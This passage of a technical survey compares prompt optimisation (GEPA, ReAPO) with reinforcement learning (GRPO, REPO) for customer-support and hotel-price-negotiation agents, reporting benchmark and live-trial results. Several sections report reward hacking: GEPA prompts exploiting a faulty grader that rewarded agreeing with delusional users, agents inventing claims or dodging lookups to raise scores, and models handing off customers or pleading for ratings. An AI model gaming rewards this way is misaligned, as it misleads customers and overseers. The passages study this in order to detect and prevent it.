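GEPA's version fills most of a page. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second query should look for the missing documents instead of paraphrasing the question. In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the model should search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

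A careful engineer could have written most of this. The Madeira example probably came from a training question, and GEPA prompts the rewriting model to include niche facts like this. Such facts can help with similar questions, but they can also make a prompt overfit.

### Six tasks with Qwen3 8B

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which had 24,000 rollouts per task. These test scores are from the latest revision of the paper. An earlier version covered fewer tasks and gave a different average.

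| Task | What the system has to do | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead in points | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | answer questions from several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 19 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 14 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | consult an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 5 | 2,426 |
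| IFBench | follow precise rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | solve maths questions | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | solve competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 6 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks and lower on one, AIME-2025. According to the abstract, GEPA's lead is 6% on average and up to 20%, which roughly matches the table if these figures are percentage points.

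Nearly all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Each has 300 test questions, so chance would typically shift the difference between two scores by about 4 points, and both leads are far larger. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is less than one point. GEPA therefore appears to have been much better at teaching the model to search and about level with GRPO elsewhere.

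The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench. It compares the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt with GRPO's whole run. Comparing complete runs of both, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts.

GEPA can also improve models whose weights a company can't train. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. A company that switches models can therefore reuse its prompt and keep much of the benefit, whereas it would have to repeat weight training.

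### What a written comment adds

Suppose the refund agent pays out without checking the delivery date. GRPO receives only a reward of 0 for the attempt, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. A comment that the agent skipped the date check identifies both the mistake and the fix. The rewriting model can turn that comment into a rule after a single conversation, and the rule applies to every later conversation.

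The results fit this explanation. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the comments listed the documents the system still had to find. GRPO never received those lists, so GEPA had more information as well as a different way of learning. Competition maths probably offers fewer lessons that a model can write down as general rules.

A prompt can't supply a skill that the model lacks. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared an original prompt with seven alternatives for judging whether evidence supports a claim. The model misjudged 49 of 120 held-out claims under all eight prompts. The prompt search made the model's judgements slightly better calibrated but did not give it a new ability to check evidence.

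### Did GRPO get a fair trial?

Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for GRPO's learning rate, KL penalty and gradient limit, and used validation scores to decide when to stop. They trained with LoRA, but updating all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer left a similar gap. This effort was reasonable but not exhaustive. Each of the 500 training steps used only four tasks. The settings also include accumulating gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those are full training steps, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times.

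*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gave reinforcement learning far more rollouts. Its team, which included two of GEPA's authors, trained the same Qwen3 8B model with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The tasks were CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, and a harder version of HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
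| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in turns | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Here reinforcement learning beat GEPA by about ten points on both tasks. On CodeIO it took 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts, or about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the original comparison. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show how many rollouts GRPO would have needed to catch up on HotpotQA.

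Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found much the same with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In two of their three settings, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, which needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimization. The better method therefore depends largely on what a rollout costs. GEPA suits a company that can afford only a few thousand simulated conversations, while a company that can run hundreds of thousands may get more from reinforcement learning.

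### Running GEPA again

GEPA's scores on small benchmarks have not replicated well. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA's published GPT-4.1 Mini prompts five times each. GEPA's reported score on AIME-2025 was 59.3%, but in the new runs the best method averaged 50.7% and GEPA scored lower. The starting prompt had scored 49.3%, so most of GEPA's reported gain on this task was probably luck.

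GEPA's biggest gains, which were on search tasks, held up in tests by Dumitrescu and colleagues. When they used GEPA to write new prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, the model's score rose from 60.2% to 69.7% on HotpotQA and from 36.9% to 57.3% on HoVer. On AIME-2025 it fell from 63.0% to 60.7%. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells agent products, and their paper promotes a rival optimiser, but their search-task results support GEPA.

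GEPA can still sometimes help with maths. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), GEPA's prompt raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which could be chance. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer after its reasoning, which also cut average response time by 30%. The GEPA results come from a single optimisation run.

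### Prompts overfit too

Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, argue that overfitting, forgetting and noisy updates persist when a system learns by changing its prompt instead of its weights. Several experiments support the claim about overfitting. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation tasks but only 5.2 on test tasks. Of the twelve that improved on validation, three scored below the original prompt on the test tasks.

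Small validation sets make this worse. *More Debate, Same Evidence* compared two sets of prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right, and found that their scores differed by more than 8 points on held-out examples. With only 24 examples, a score near 67% has a standard error of almost 10 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also used 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks with entirely new topics, the optimised prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a real gain but smaller than on validation. Scores rose on 287 tasks and fell on 147.

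Overfitting is sometimes visible in the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of an agent that uses the command line, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The new text consisted of named lessons from individual tasks, some with details that applied only to those tasks, and it hurt performance on others. *TextReg* (2026) warns that such a prompt may still do well on held-out tasks from the same source and fail only when the tasks change. A shop could miss the problem if it optimises and tests a prompt on tickets from the same month.

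An optimised prompt can also exploit a faulty grader. Biddulph and Carroll tested GEPA and reinforcement learning with rewards that had known faults. In one setting, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically. GEPA's prompts raised the faulty reward, while the quality the researchers wanted generally fell. The prompts usually described the exploit in plain language, but it appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

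When another model deleted the instructions that encouraged the exploit, the exploit became less common and true quality rose. The researchers had told that model which exploit to remove. In most runs they had also instructed GEPA to look for exploits, because the models that rewrote the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting them. Faults in a company's own prompts may be harder to find. But an engineer who reads "approve the refund if the customer sounds upset" in a prompt can delete it, which isn't possible when the same behavior is stored in trained weights.

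### Combining prompts and weights

A company can combine the two methods. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) first optimised the prompts with MIPROv2, an older optimiser, and then trained the model with GRPO. Across three tasks and two 8-billion-parameter models, the combination beat optimised prompts alone by 5% and GRPO alone by 3% on average.

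The longer runs by Tiwari and colleagues make this less clear. Running GEPA once before reinforcement learning gave almost exactly the same result as reinforcement learning alone. They attribute this to long training eventually teaching the model whatever the prompt had taught it. The best results came from alternating the two, with GEPA writing new prompts for the current model every six training steps.

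The prompt and the weights then adapt to each other. On a separate test with HoVer-hard, the weights from this method scored 21.2% with their own prompt but 17.9% with one optimised for the original model. Running GEPA on a model trained by reinforcement learning alone raised its score from 16.4% to 19.3%. A company that trains its agent should therefore optimise the prompt again after training.

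Prompts can also help a model get the first successes that GRPO needs on hard tasks. On a path-finding puzzle that the original model almost never solved, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When training alternated between reinforcement learning and GEPA, the model began to earn reward after about 50 steps. *P^2O* (2026) builds on this idea and evolves prompts only for the tasks where ordinary attempts provide little training signal.

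Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes the prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write prompts for a second model, which does the task. The prompt writer reads ten of the task model's attempts and writes a new prompt. Its reward is the task model's accuracy on the same ten questions with that prompt. The task model's weights don't change, so it can be a hosted model.

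On a set of puzzles, the task model scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained writer's prompts also outperformed GEPA's on this benchmark and on one other. On a planning benchmark, the task model scored 46.6% with the trained writer's prompts, 50.8% with GEPA's and 58.1% with Claude Opus 5's. None of these were business tasks, and the experiment did not include training the task model directly.

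### Five business tasks

ReAPO, the optimiser from Dumitrescu and colleagues, is a single agent that improves one prompt over several rounds. It runs the system on the training tasks, looks for common causes among up to 15 of the worst failures, and rewrites the prompt. If the score falls, it usually goes back to the earlier version.

The team tested ReAPO and GEPA on five business tasks for agents with tools. GPT-5 was both the agent and the optimiser. The table gives average scores over five trials for four of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

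| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim history | 57.3 (55.3–59.5) | 90.3 (86.1–94.4) | 80.2 (76.5–82.9) |
| Meeting management | 44.0 (39.2–48.3) | 70.0 (65.6–74.3) | 85.9 (81.0–88.5) |
| Product questions | 83.7 (80.0–86.7) | 73.3 (65.9–78.5) | 92.6 (90.4–94.8) |
| Customer-support triage | 75.5 (74.8–76.4) | 75.5 (74.8–76.4) | 75.5 (74.8–76.4) |

On the fifth task, turning questions into database queries, ReAPO finished 4.1 points ahead of GEPA.

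The gains on insurance claims and meetings are very large for a change of prompt, but the results also include clear failures. GEPA's prompt made the product agent about ten points worse. GEPA may have overfitted, because it had no separate validation set in these tests and chose its prompts using the same tasks it had learned from. ReAPO also chose its prompts on training tasks, yet improved this agent.

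On insurance claims, an early ReAPO prompt instructed the agent to give its answer as plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some attempts ended without a scored answer. Every later version repeated the mistake because ReAPO develops only one prompt at a time. GEPA keeps a pool of alternative prompts, which protects it from getting stuck in this way.

Another test supports the idea that written diagnosis helps most with unfamiliar work. With the cheaper GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent, ReAPO raised the meeting-management score from 51.4 to 71.1. When the team gave ReAPO only overall scores, without individual failures, its prompt scored 36.1, worse than the original prompt. On database queries, where GPT-5's training probably already covered good practice, the same restriction lowered the score by less than a point.

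Neither optimiser improved customer-support triage, in which a system of several agents routes enquiries. Changes to the prompt kept disrupting the system's tool calls, so both optimisers returned the original. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent, ReAPO changed the prompt, and the score fell from 79.8 to 76.3. Dumitrescu and colleagues did not train any weights, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would have done better on this task. An optimised prompt also fell short for the support agent in the next section.

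## A customer-support agent: rewriting the prompt, training on claims, and going live

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent that Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues built at the technology company T-Tech. The agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. The team tried prompt optimisation, SFT and GRPO on the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, then tested the trained versions with real customers.

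The agent has seven tools for looking up customers' applications and the programme's rules. It then answers, asks a question, hands the conversation to a human operator, or sends the customer back to general routing. Unlike the agent in ThinkingBox, it can't change any records, so there is no final database state to check and the reward has to be based on what the agent writes.

### What operators know and the agent doesn't

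Past replies by human operators are the obvious training target, and most are accurate. A manual check suggested that operators had made mistakes in at most about 5% of the cases inspected. But operators can see records that the agent can't. If an operator sees a scheduled payment and promises the bonus by Friday, a model that imitates the reply learns to promise dates it can't look up.

The team measured the problem with a separate checking agent called Walker, which runs on GPT-5.2. Walker splits each reply into single factual claims and looks for each one in the programme's documents and the customer's records. It found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims. Only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete.

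Walker flags too many claims. In a test on 100 examples, it caught 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its flags were correct. If those rates hold for all the replies, the true share of unsupported claims is closer to 18% than 25%. Editors and developers reviewed the flags, added missing rules to the documents and extended the tools.

The team also tried to repair the replies by having a model rewrite each one using only supported claims. Deleting a claim, however, can leave an answer that is true but no longer solves the problem. After SFT on these rewrites, the agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% after SFT on conversations generated by GPT-5.5.

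### A reward built from claims

For GRPO, the team kept only the verified claims from each operator reply and used them as a partial answer key. GPT-5.5 gives each of the agent's answers two scores. Precision, $p$, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its factual claims. Coverage, $c$, measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer includes. The reward is

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,p\,q\big) \times w$$

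where $q$ is the share of the necessary document sections that the agent looked up. The factor $w$ is 1 for a clean answer and falls if the agent breaks a rule, misses the customer's need or writes far too much. Telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn, for example, cuts the reward by 30%.

Suppose a customer asks why her bonus hasn't arrived, and the operator's reply contained four claims:

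| Operator's claim | Where Walker finds support | Use in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The friend has to make a purchase first | programme rules | target |
| The friend hasn't made one yet | customer's records | target |
| The status updates within 96 hours of the last step | programme rules | target |
| A colleague is already reviewing the case | nowhere | dropped |

The next table shows the scores for three possible answers, assuming that the agent looked up the right rules each time and lost no points for violations. Precision ($p$) and coverage ($c$) are simple fractions. The table also shows F1, or $2pc/(p+c)$, a standard way to combine the two, which the team originally chose.

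| Answer | $p$ | $c$ | F1 | $p(0.3+0.7c)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two targets, nothing invented | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| B: all three targets, plus an invented payment date | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C: one true fact, no targets | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Under F1, answer B beats answer A because including the third target raises its score more than the invented date lowers it. The final formula ranks A above B. It also gives C some credit, so an honest answer that misses the operator's points still scores higher than a fabricated one.

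The formula doesn't remove the problem entirely. The group average here is 0.79, so GRPO makes all of answer B more likely, including the invented date. GRPO makes that sentence less likely only in groups with better answers. The team used eight attempts per conversation and, as in LOOP, did not divide by the standard deviation.

### What each reward produced

The team tested each version on 500 real conversations that the existing bot had passed to an operator. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers in which a GPT-5.5 judge finds an unsupported or distorted claim, or a broken response rule. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that address what the customer needs.

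| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned prompt, no training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Evolved prompt, no training | 58.6% | 84.8% | 70.9% |
| GRPO, coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| GRPO, F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1 with credit for looking things up | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
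| The same, with a penalty for broken rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| New formula in place of F1 | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Ten specific checks in place of the general penalty | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Final reward, with limits on length and format | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The simpler rewards failed in predictable ways. With coverage alone, the agent could add anything without losing reward, and with precision alone, it could protect its score by saying little. Under F1, it almost stopped consulting the documents and answered from memory, so the team added credit for looking things up. Doubling that credit made hallucinations more common again, perhaps because answers then reached the maximum reward of 1 too easily.

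The ten specific checks raised intent match by ten points. They were based on comments from professional assessors, who read 674 of the agent's answers and noted problems such as confusing the inviter with the friend or ignoring a customer's frustration. The team kept a check only if the trained agent failed it in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than human operators did.

The team used these 500 conversations to choose between versions, so they are validation tasks rather than held-out ones. On 500 new conversations from two weeks later, the final agent's hallucination rate was 7.1%, compared with 11.2% for the SFT version, so there is little sign of overfitting to the first set.

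GPT-5.5 also supplied the training scores, which raises the same concern about shared blind spots as the earlier experiments with judges. Three other models, two of them from different companies, also gave the GRPO agent a lower hallucination rate than the SFT agent. But their estimates for the GRPO agent ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%, so the ranking is more reliable than any one figure.

### How far the prompt got

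To rewrite the prompt, the team used ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary optimiser, starting from instructions that engineers had already tuned by hand. GPT-5.5 wrote 50 alternatives, and Qwen tried each on 100 training conversations. The best one raised F1 on those conversations from 0.440 to 0.481. On the 500 test conversations, it lowered the hallucination rate by 10 points but also lowered intent match by 4.2 points.

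The final GRPO agent hallucinated in 8.6% of its answers, compared with 58.6% for the evolved prompt. This 50-point gap is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the prompt search optimised plain F1 rather than the improved reward. GRPO trained on plain F1 hallucinated in 32.5% of its answers, so it led by about 26 points with a similar objective, and the later work on the reward accounts for the other 24.

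GRPO also used far more attempts, about 82,000 over its 40 steps, compared with roughly 5,000 for the prompt search. The assessors' ten checks would be easy to write into a prompt, but the team didn't test that. GRPO would probably still have done better on hallucinations because its lead was so large, but it scored 13 points below the evolved prompt on intent match.

Prompting worked far better with a stronger model. GPT-5.5, using the same tools, hallucinated in 17.5% of answers and had an intent match of 86.0%. When it also had to criticise and revise its own draft, the hallucination rate fell to 15.8% and the intent match fell to 82.9%.

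### Choosing an agent on live traffic

In a nine-day trial, the team randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of four agents or to the existing bot, which followed a hand-built dialogue tree with prewritten answers. The trial measured automation, the share of conversations closed without a human operator. Professional assessors also reviewed 800 conversations from each trained version for critical errors, without knowing which agent they were reading.

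| Agent | Hallucinations offline | Intent match offline | Automation | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot | – | – | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 16–18% | 83–86% | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| GRPO, final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, operator style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |

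The best GRPO agent performed about as well as prompted GPT-5.5; the 0.8-point gap is well within chance for groups of this size. Its 2.2-point lead over SFT is probably real but small. SFT alone had gained 18.9 points over the old scripted bot, so most of the improvement in automation came from switching to a language-model agent, regardless of how the team trained it. GRPO had a clearer advantage over SFT in accuracy. Assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 5.0% of SFT's.

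The team chose GRPO over GPT-5.5 to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier, not because it automated more. They didn't try the evolved prompt on customers.

The offline ranking only partly matched the live results. Among the three trained agents, those that hallucinated less automated more, but GPT-5.5 automated the most despite a middling hallucination rate. Ranking the agents by intent match would have put the winning GRPO agent last.

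The operator-style agent is the clearest case of a misleading proxy. Its reward favoured answers that resembled templates of good operator replies in structure, detail and tone. A judge preferred its answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. The team had checked this judge against human preferences on 1,500 pairs of answers. Yet the operator-style agent's automation rate was 5.8 points lower than the final agent's. The style reward may not fully explain this gap, because the operator-style agent also trained on an earlier formula and hallucinated more.

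A simulator can mislead in the same way. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in food-delivery support, using self-distillation instead of PPO or GRPO. Their first version completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model, but customer satisfaction was 4.6 points lower than with GPT-5.4. Closing the gap took several more rounds of training on the model's failures with real customers.

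Offline scores did predict online results at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. The team changed the prompts, tools and underlying model but trained no weights. Versions that failed fewer offline checks consistently got better customer ratings. The share of customers served without a human rose by 29 points, though from a weak starting point, since the earlier agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer. The offline checks looked for specific failures, such as not looking up the delivery data, which may be why they predicted online results better than a score for operator-like style did.

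### The test against the old bot, and after launch

Stoianov and colleagues then ran an eight-day A/B test of the final GRPO agent against the old bot, with about 17,600 conversations on each side. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, a gain of 17.5 points (95% interval 16.4 to 18.8). Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%, from 134 to 93 seconds.

The test compared two complete systems, so the gain also reflects better documents and tools. One new tool finds applications that were never linked to the friend who made them. The agent used it in only 2% of conversations, so it can account for at most 2 percentage points of the gain.

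The share of conversations that needed an operator fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but operator time averaged over all conversations fell by only 34%. The conversations that still reached an operator must therefore have taken about a quarter longer on average, roughly 376 seconds instead of 299. The agent presumably handled the easier cases and left the harder ones. A company that multiplies its automation rate by its old average handling time will overestimate its savings.

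After launch, weekly automation ranged from 84.4% to 87.8% over four full weeks. The average customer rating was about 4.1 out of 5, down from 4.38 during the A/B test, and assessors found some kind of error in 12.1% of consultations, up from 9.3%. Automation had risen while both quality measures got slightly worse, which is a pattern a company should watch for, although the mix of questions and the sampling of reviews may have changed and there was no longer a control group.

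### Closed or solved

A conversation can close without an operator because the agent solved the problem or because the customer gave up, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, which describes an earlier T-Tech system, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) counted a session as automated if the customer stopped replying for long enough, and treated any later message as a new session. A customer who left in frustration and wrote again the next day could therefore count as a success. To guard against this, the team used blind reviews to check whether each case had been resolved correctly.

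Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, study customers who leave a chat without saying so, which makes abandonment hard to measure. To detect it, Stoianov and colleagues tracked several other outcomes in the A/B test:

| Measure | Old bot | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer wrote again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
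| Customer wrote again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Assessors found at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Fewer of the agent's customers came back than the bot's, which suggests that most of the extra closures were not customers giving up. But this advantage shrank between the second and fifth day, when another 10.9% of the agent's conversations led to a repeat contact, compared with 8.6% of the bot's. The agent may therefore have postponed some problems instead of solving them.

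Repeat contact also doesn't count customers who give up for good. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Ratings don't fill this gap, because customers rated fewer than one in ten conversations with the agent. The small drop in the average rating could be due to chance. The assessors' reviews strongly favour the agent, and they are the best evidence here because they don't depend on what the customer does next.

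A better measure would be the share of conversations that closed without an operator and led to no further contact within five days. The published totals only narrow this share to 41–60% for the agent and 21–57% for the bot. If customers were equally likely to return whether or not an operator had closed the conversation, the shares would be about 49% and 36%, and the gain would be 12 points instead of 17.5. Any company with chat logs can calculate the share directly.

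An evaluation can also mislead when it measures what the agent says instead of what happens to the customer. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an A/B test in which the share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate at which users reached a person hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

Satisfaction can also be misleading on its own. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its ratings by passing difficult or angry customers to humans. In an extreme case from the food-delivery project, one training method produced a model that handed customers over immediately.

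### OlaMind: a sum of many rewards

ByteDance's OlaMind, another support model trained with GRPO, has a broader reward and a stricter online measure. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026) first trained it with SFT on reasoning and strategies that a language model had extracted from expert operators' conversations, then with GRPO in two stages.

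In the first stage, a language-model judge scored each answer on dialogue quality, compliance with company policy, tool use, and a list of criteria written for that case. The second stage added penalties for excessive length, banned wording, hallucinations, and risky statements such as promising an outcome the platform can't guarantee. Hallucinations had a weight of 3 and most other terms a weight of 1, so one hallucination subtracted three quarters of the maximum total of the four quality scores.

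OlaMind adds its rewards, so high marks for tone can partly make up for a false claim. T-Tech's formula multiplies them, so an answer whose claims have no support earns nothing, however well it is written.

The results for ByteDance's strongest base model show what each stage changed:

| Version | Overall score | Hallucinations | Risky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 23.7% | 31.1% |
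| After SFT | 71.1 | 43.9% | 11.1% |
| After the first GRPO stage | 79.7 | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| After the second GRPO stage | 83.6 | 19.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 70.6 | 16.5% | 40.6% |

Imitation made the model safer in some ways but nearly doubled its hallucinations, roughly as expected from T-Tech's analysis of operator replies. The second GRPO stage reversed that increase. Without the hallucination penalty, the final rate was at least eight points higher.

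OlaMind's overall lead over GPT-5.2 is less informative, because the benchmark measures much the same qualities as the reward, and GPT-5.2 was not trained on them. GPT-5.2 still hallucinated less than OlaMind.

The online tests compared OlaMind with ByteDance's existing language-model system, a harder baseline than T-Tech's scripted bot. A session counted as a success only if the user marked it as resolved, not if they left silently.

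| Service | Version | Change in resolved sessions | Change in human takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | SFT only | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Community support | SFT and GRPO | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestream support | SFT only | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestream support | SFT and GRPO | +18.42% | −7.12% |

In both services, SFT alone achieved a little over 40% of the full system's gain in resolved sessions. This suggests that GRPO contributed substantially, though the two versions ran on different numbers of sessions and the comparison isn't direct. The researchers don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If half of all sessions had been resolved before, a rise of 28.92% would bring the share to about 64% if it is relative, or 79% if it is in percentage points. They also didn't test a rewritten prompt for the existing system.

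User ratings also have a weakness, because an agent can get more of them by asking. One of the sample replies used to write the scoring criteria ends with a long plea for a good rating, and such requests count as irrelevant under the criteria for that case.

The results by type of question are also mixed. For one type of community question, human takeovers fell by 26.32% while resolved sessions rose by only 8.18%. If those figures are percentage points, many of the customers who no longer reached a person didn't report a solution.

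## Selling and price negotiation: rewards for persuasion

A support agent succeeds when the customer gets a correct answer, but a sales agent has to change someone's decision. A reward for changing the decision is the same whether the agent used a false argument or a good one.

Fliggy, Alibaba's online travel agency, has an agent that phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it from the open model Qwen3-32B and describe the training in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*. Each task has a target price and, in urgent cases, a higher limit that Fliggy will still accept. If the target is 100 yuan and the limit is 120, the agent should take an offer of 90 immediately. At 110 it should push once more and then accept, and at 130 it should keep bargaining or end the call. It also has to distinguish the price guests see from the smaller amount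 the hotel receives, sometimes for several rooms in one call.

### Three scores in one reward

The training method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), scores each reply in three ways. A reward model, trained on 6,632 examples that Fliggy's negotiators and language experts helped to produce, gives the main score. A language-model judge deducts points under a written rubric: 5 for ignoring an upset manager, 20 for offering a service outside the agent's job, and 30 for treating silence as consent. Simple rules search the text for faults such as mixed languages or leaked reasoning. The three scores combine as

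$$E = \text{clip}(E_{\text{judge}} + E_{\text{rules}},\,-100,\,100) \qquad R = R_{\text{model}} + |R_{\text{model}}|\,\frac{E}{100}$$

where $R$ is the final reward. The judge and the rules can therefore at most double the reward model's score or cancel it. REPO then passes the reward to a value model and generalised advantage estimation, as PPO does, but uses no KL penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives a reply a score of 2, and the value model had predicted a reward of 1.5:

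| Fault in the reply | Deduction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Offers a service outside its job | 20 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Treats silence as consent | 30 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Training makes the third reply less likely, but it also makes the second slightly more likely, despite its fault. The limit on deductions keeps a badly written rule from outweighing the reward model's score, but it also lets a persuasive reply that breaks a rule receive a higher reward than a duller one that breaks none.

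Each reward source covers gaps in the others. The reward model's examples contain a lot of bargaining, so an agent trained on it alone may keep negotiating after the manager has agreed. The judge can catch that, but Zeng and colleagues found it hard to describe in a rubric what makes the best human negotiators sound natural. Rules are fast and predictable, but they can't be used to check whether a reply makes sense.

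The judge and the rules are also easy to update. When the agent used the internal term "work-order" with hotels, the team could add a rule against it without collecting new preference data. But the researchers didn't train versions with one source removed, so it is unclear how much each source contributes.

Simply adding rewards together can hurt performance. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a ByteDance agent that phones people about credit offers and coupons. When they added a reward for correct facts to a reward for good replies, both qualities were lower than when they trained on each reward separately, and training was much less stable. They solved this by training the model on the facts first, then using a frozen copy of it as the reference for the KL penalty. The second reward could then improve the agent's wording while the penalty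 kept the agent close to the model trained on facts.

### What happened on real calls

Three experts rated the Fliggy agent on 30 real conversations, and on 45 others chosen because an earlier model had handled them badly:

| Version | Average rating out of 5 | Conversations with an excellent reply | Bad cases fixed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 3.43 | 4 of 30 | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.80 | 10 of 30 | 18 of 45 |
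| GRPO | 4.30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 45 |
| REPO | 4.63 | 20 of 30 | 34 of 45 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of better and worse replies, without rollouts. Ordinary PPO made the ratings worse than before training.

REPO's lead over the untrained model is convincing. Its 0.33-point lead over GRPO is less certain because it was measured on 30 conversations. GRPO also had only three attempts per group, so the average it compared each attempt with was very rough. A larger group might have narrowed the gap.

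Fliggy then ran an A/B test on 9,653 conversations against its existing system, which identifies what the manager wants and follows a set dialogue. The share of calls in which the hotel responded after the agent's first line rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. Task success, the share of price requests that ended in agreement, rose from 19.32% to 25.26%. Zeng and colleagues say this rate is comparable to that of their human negotiators.

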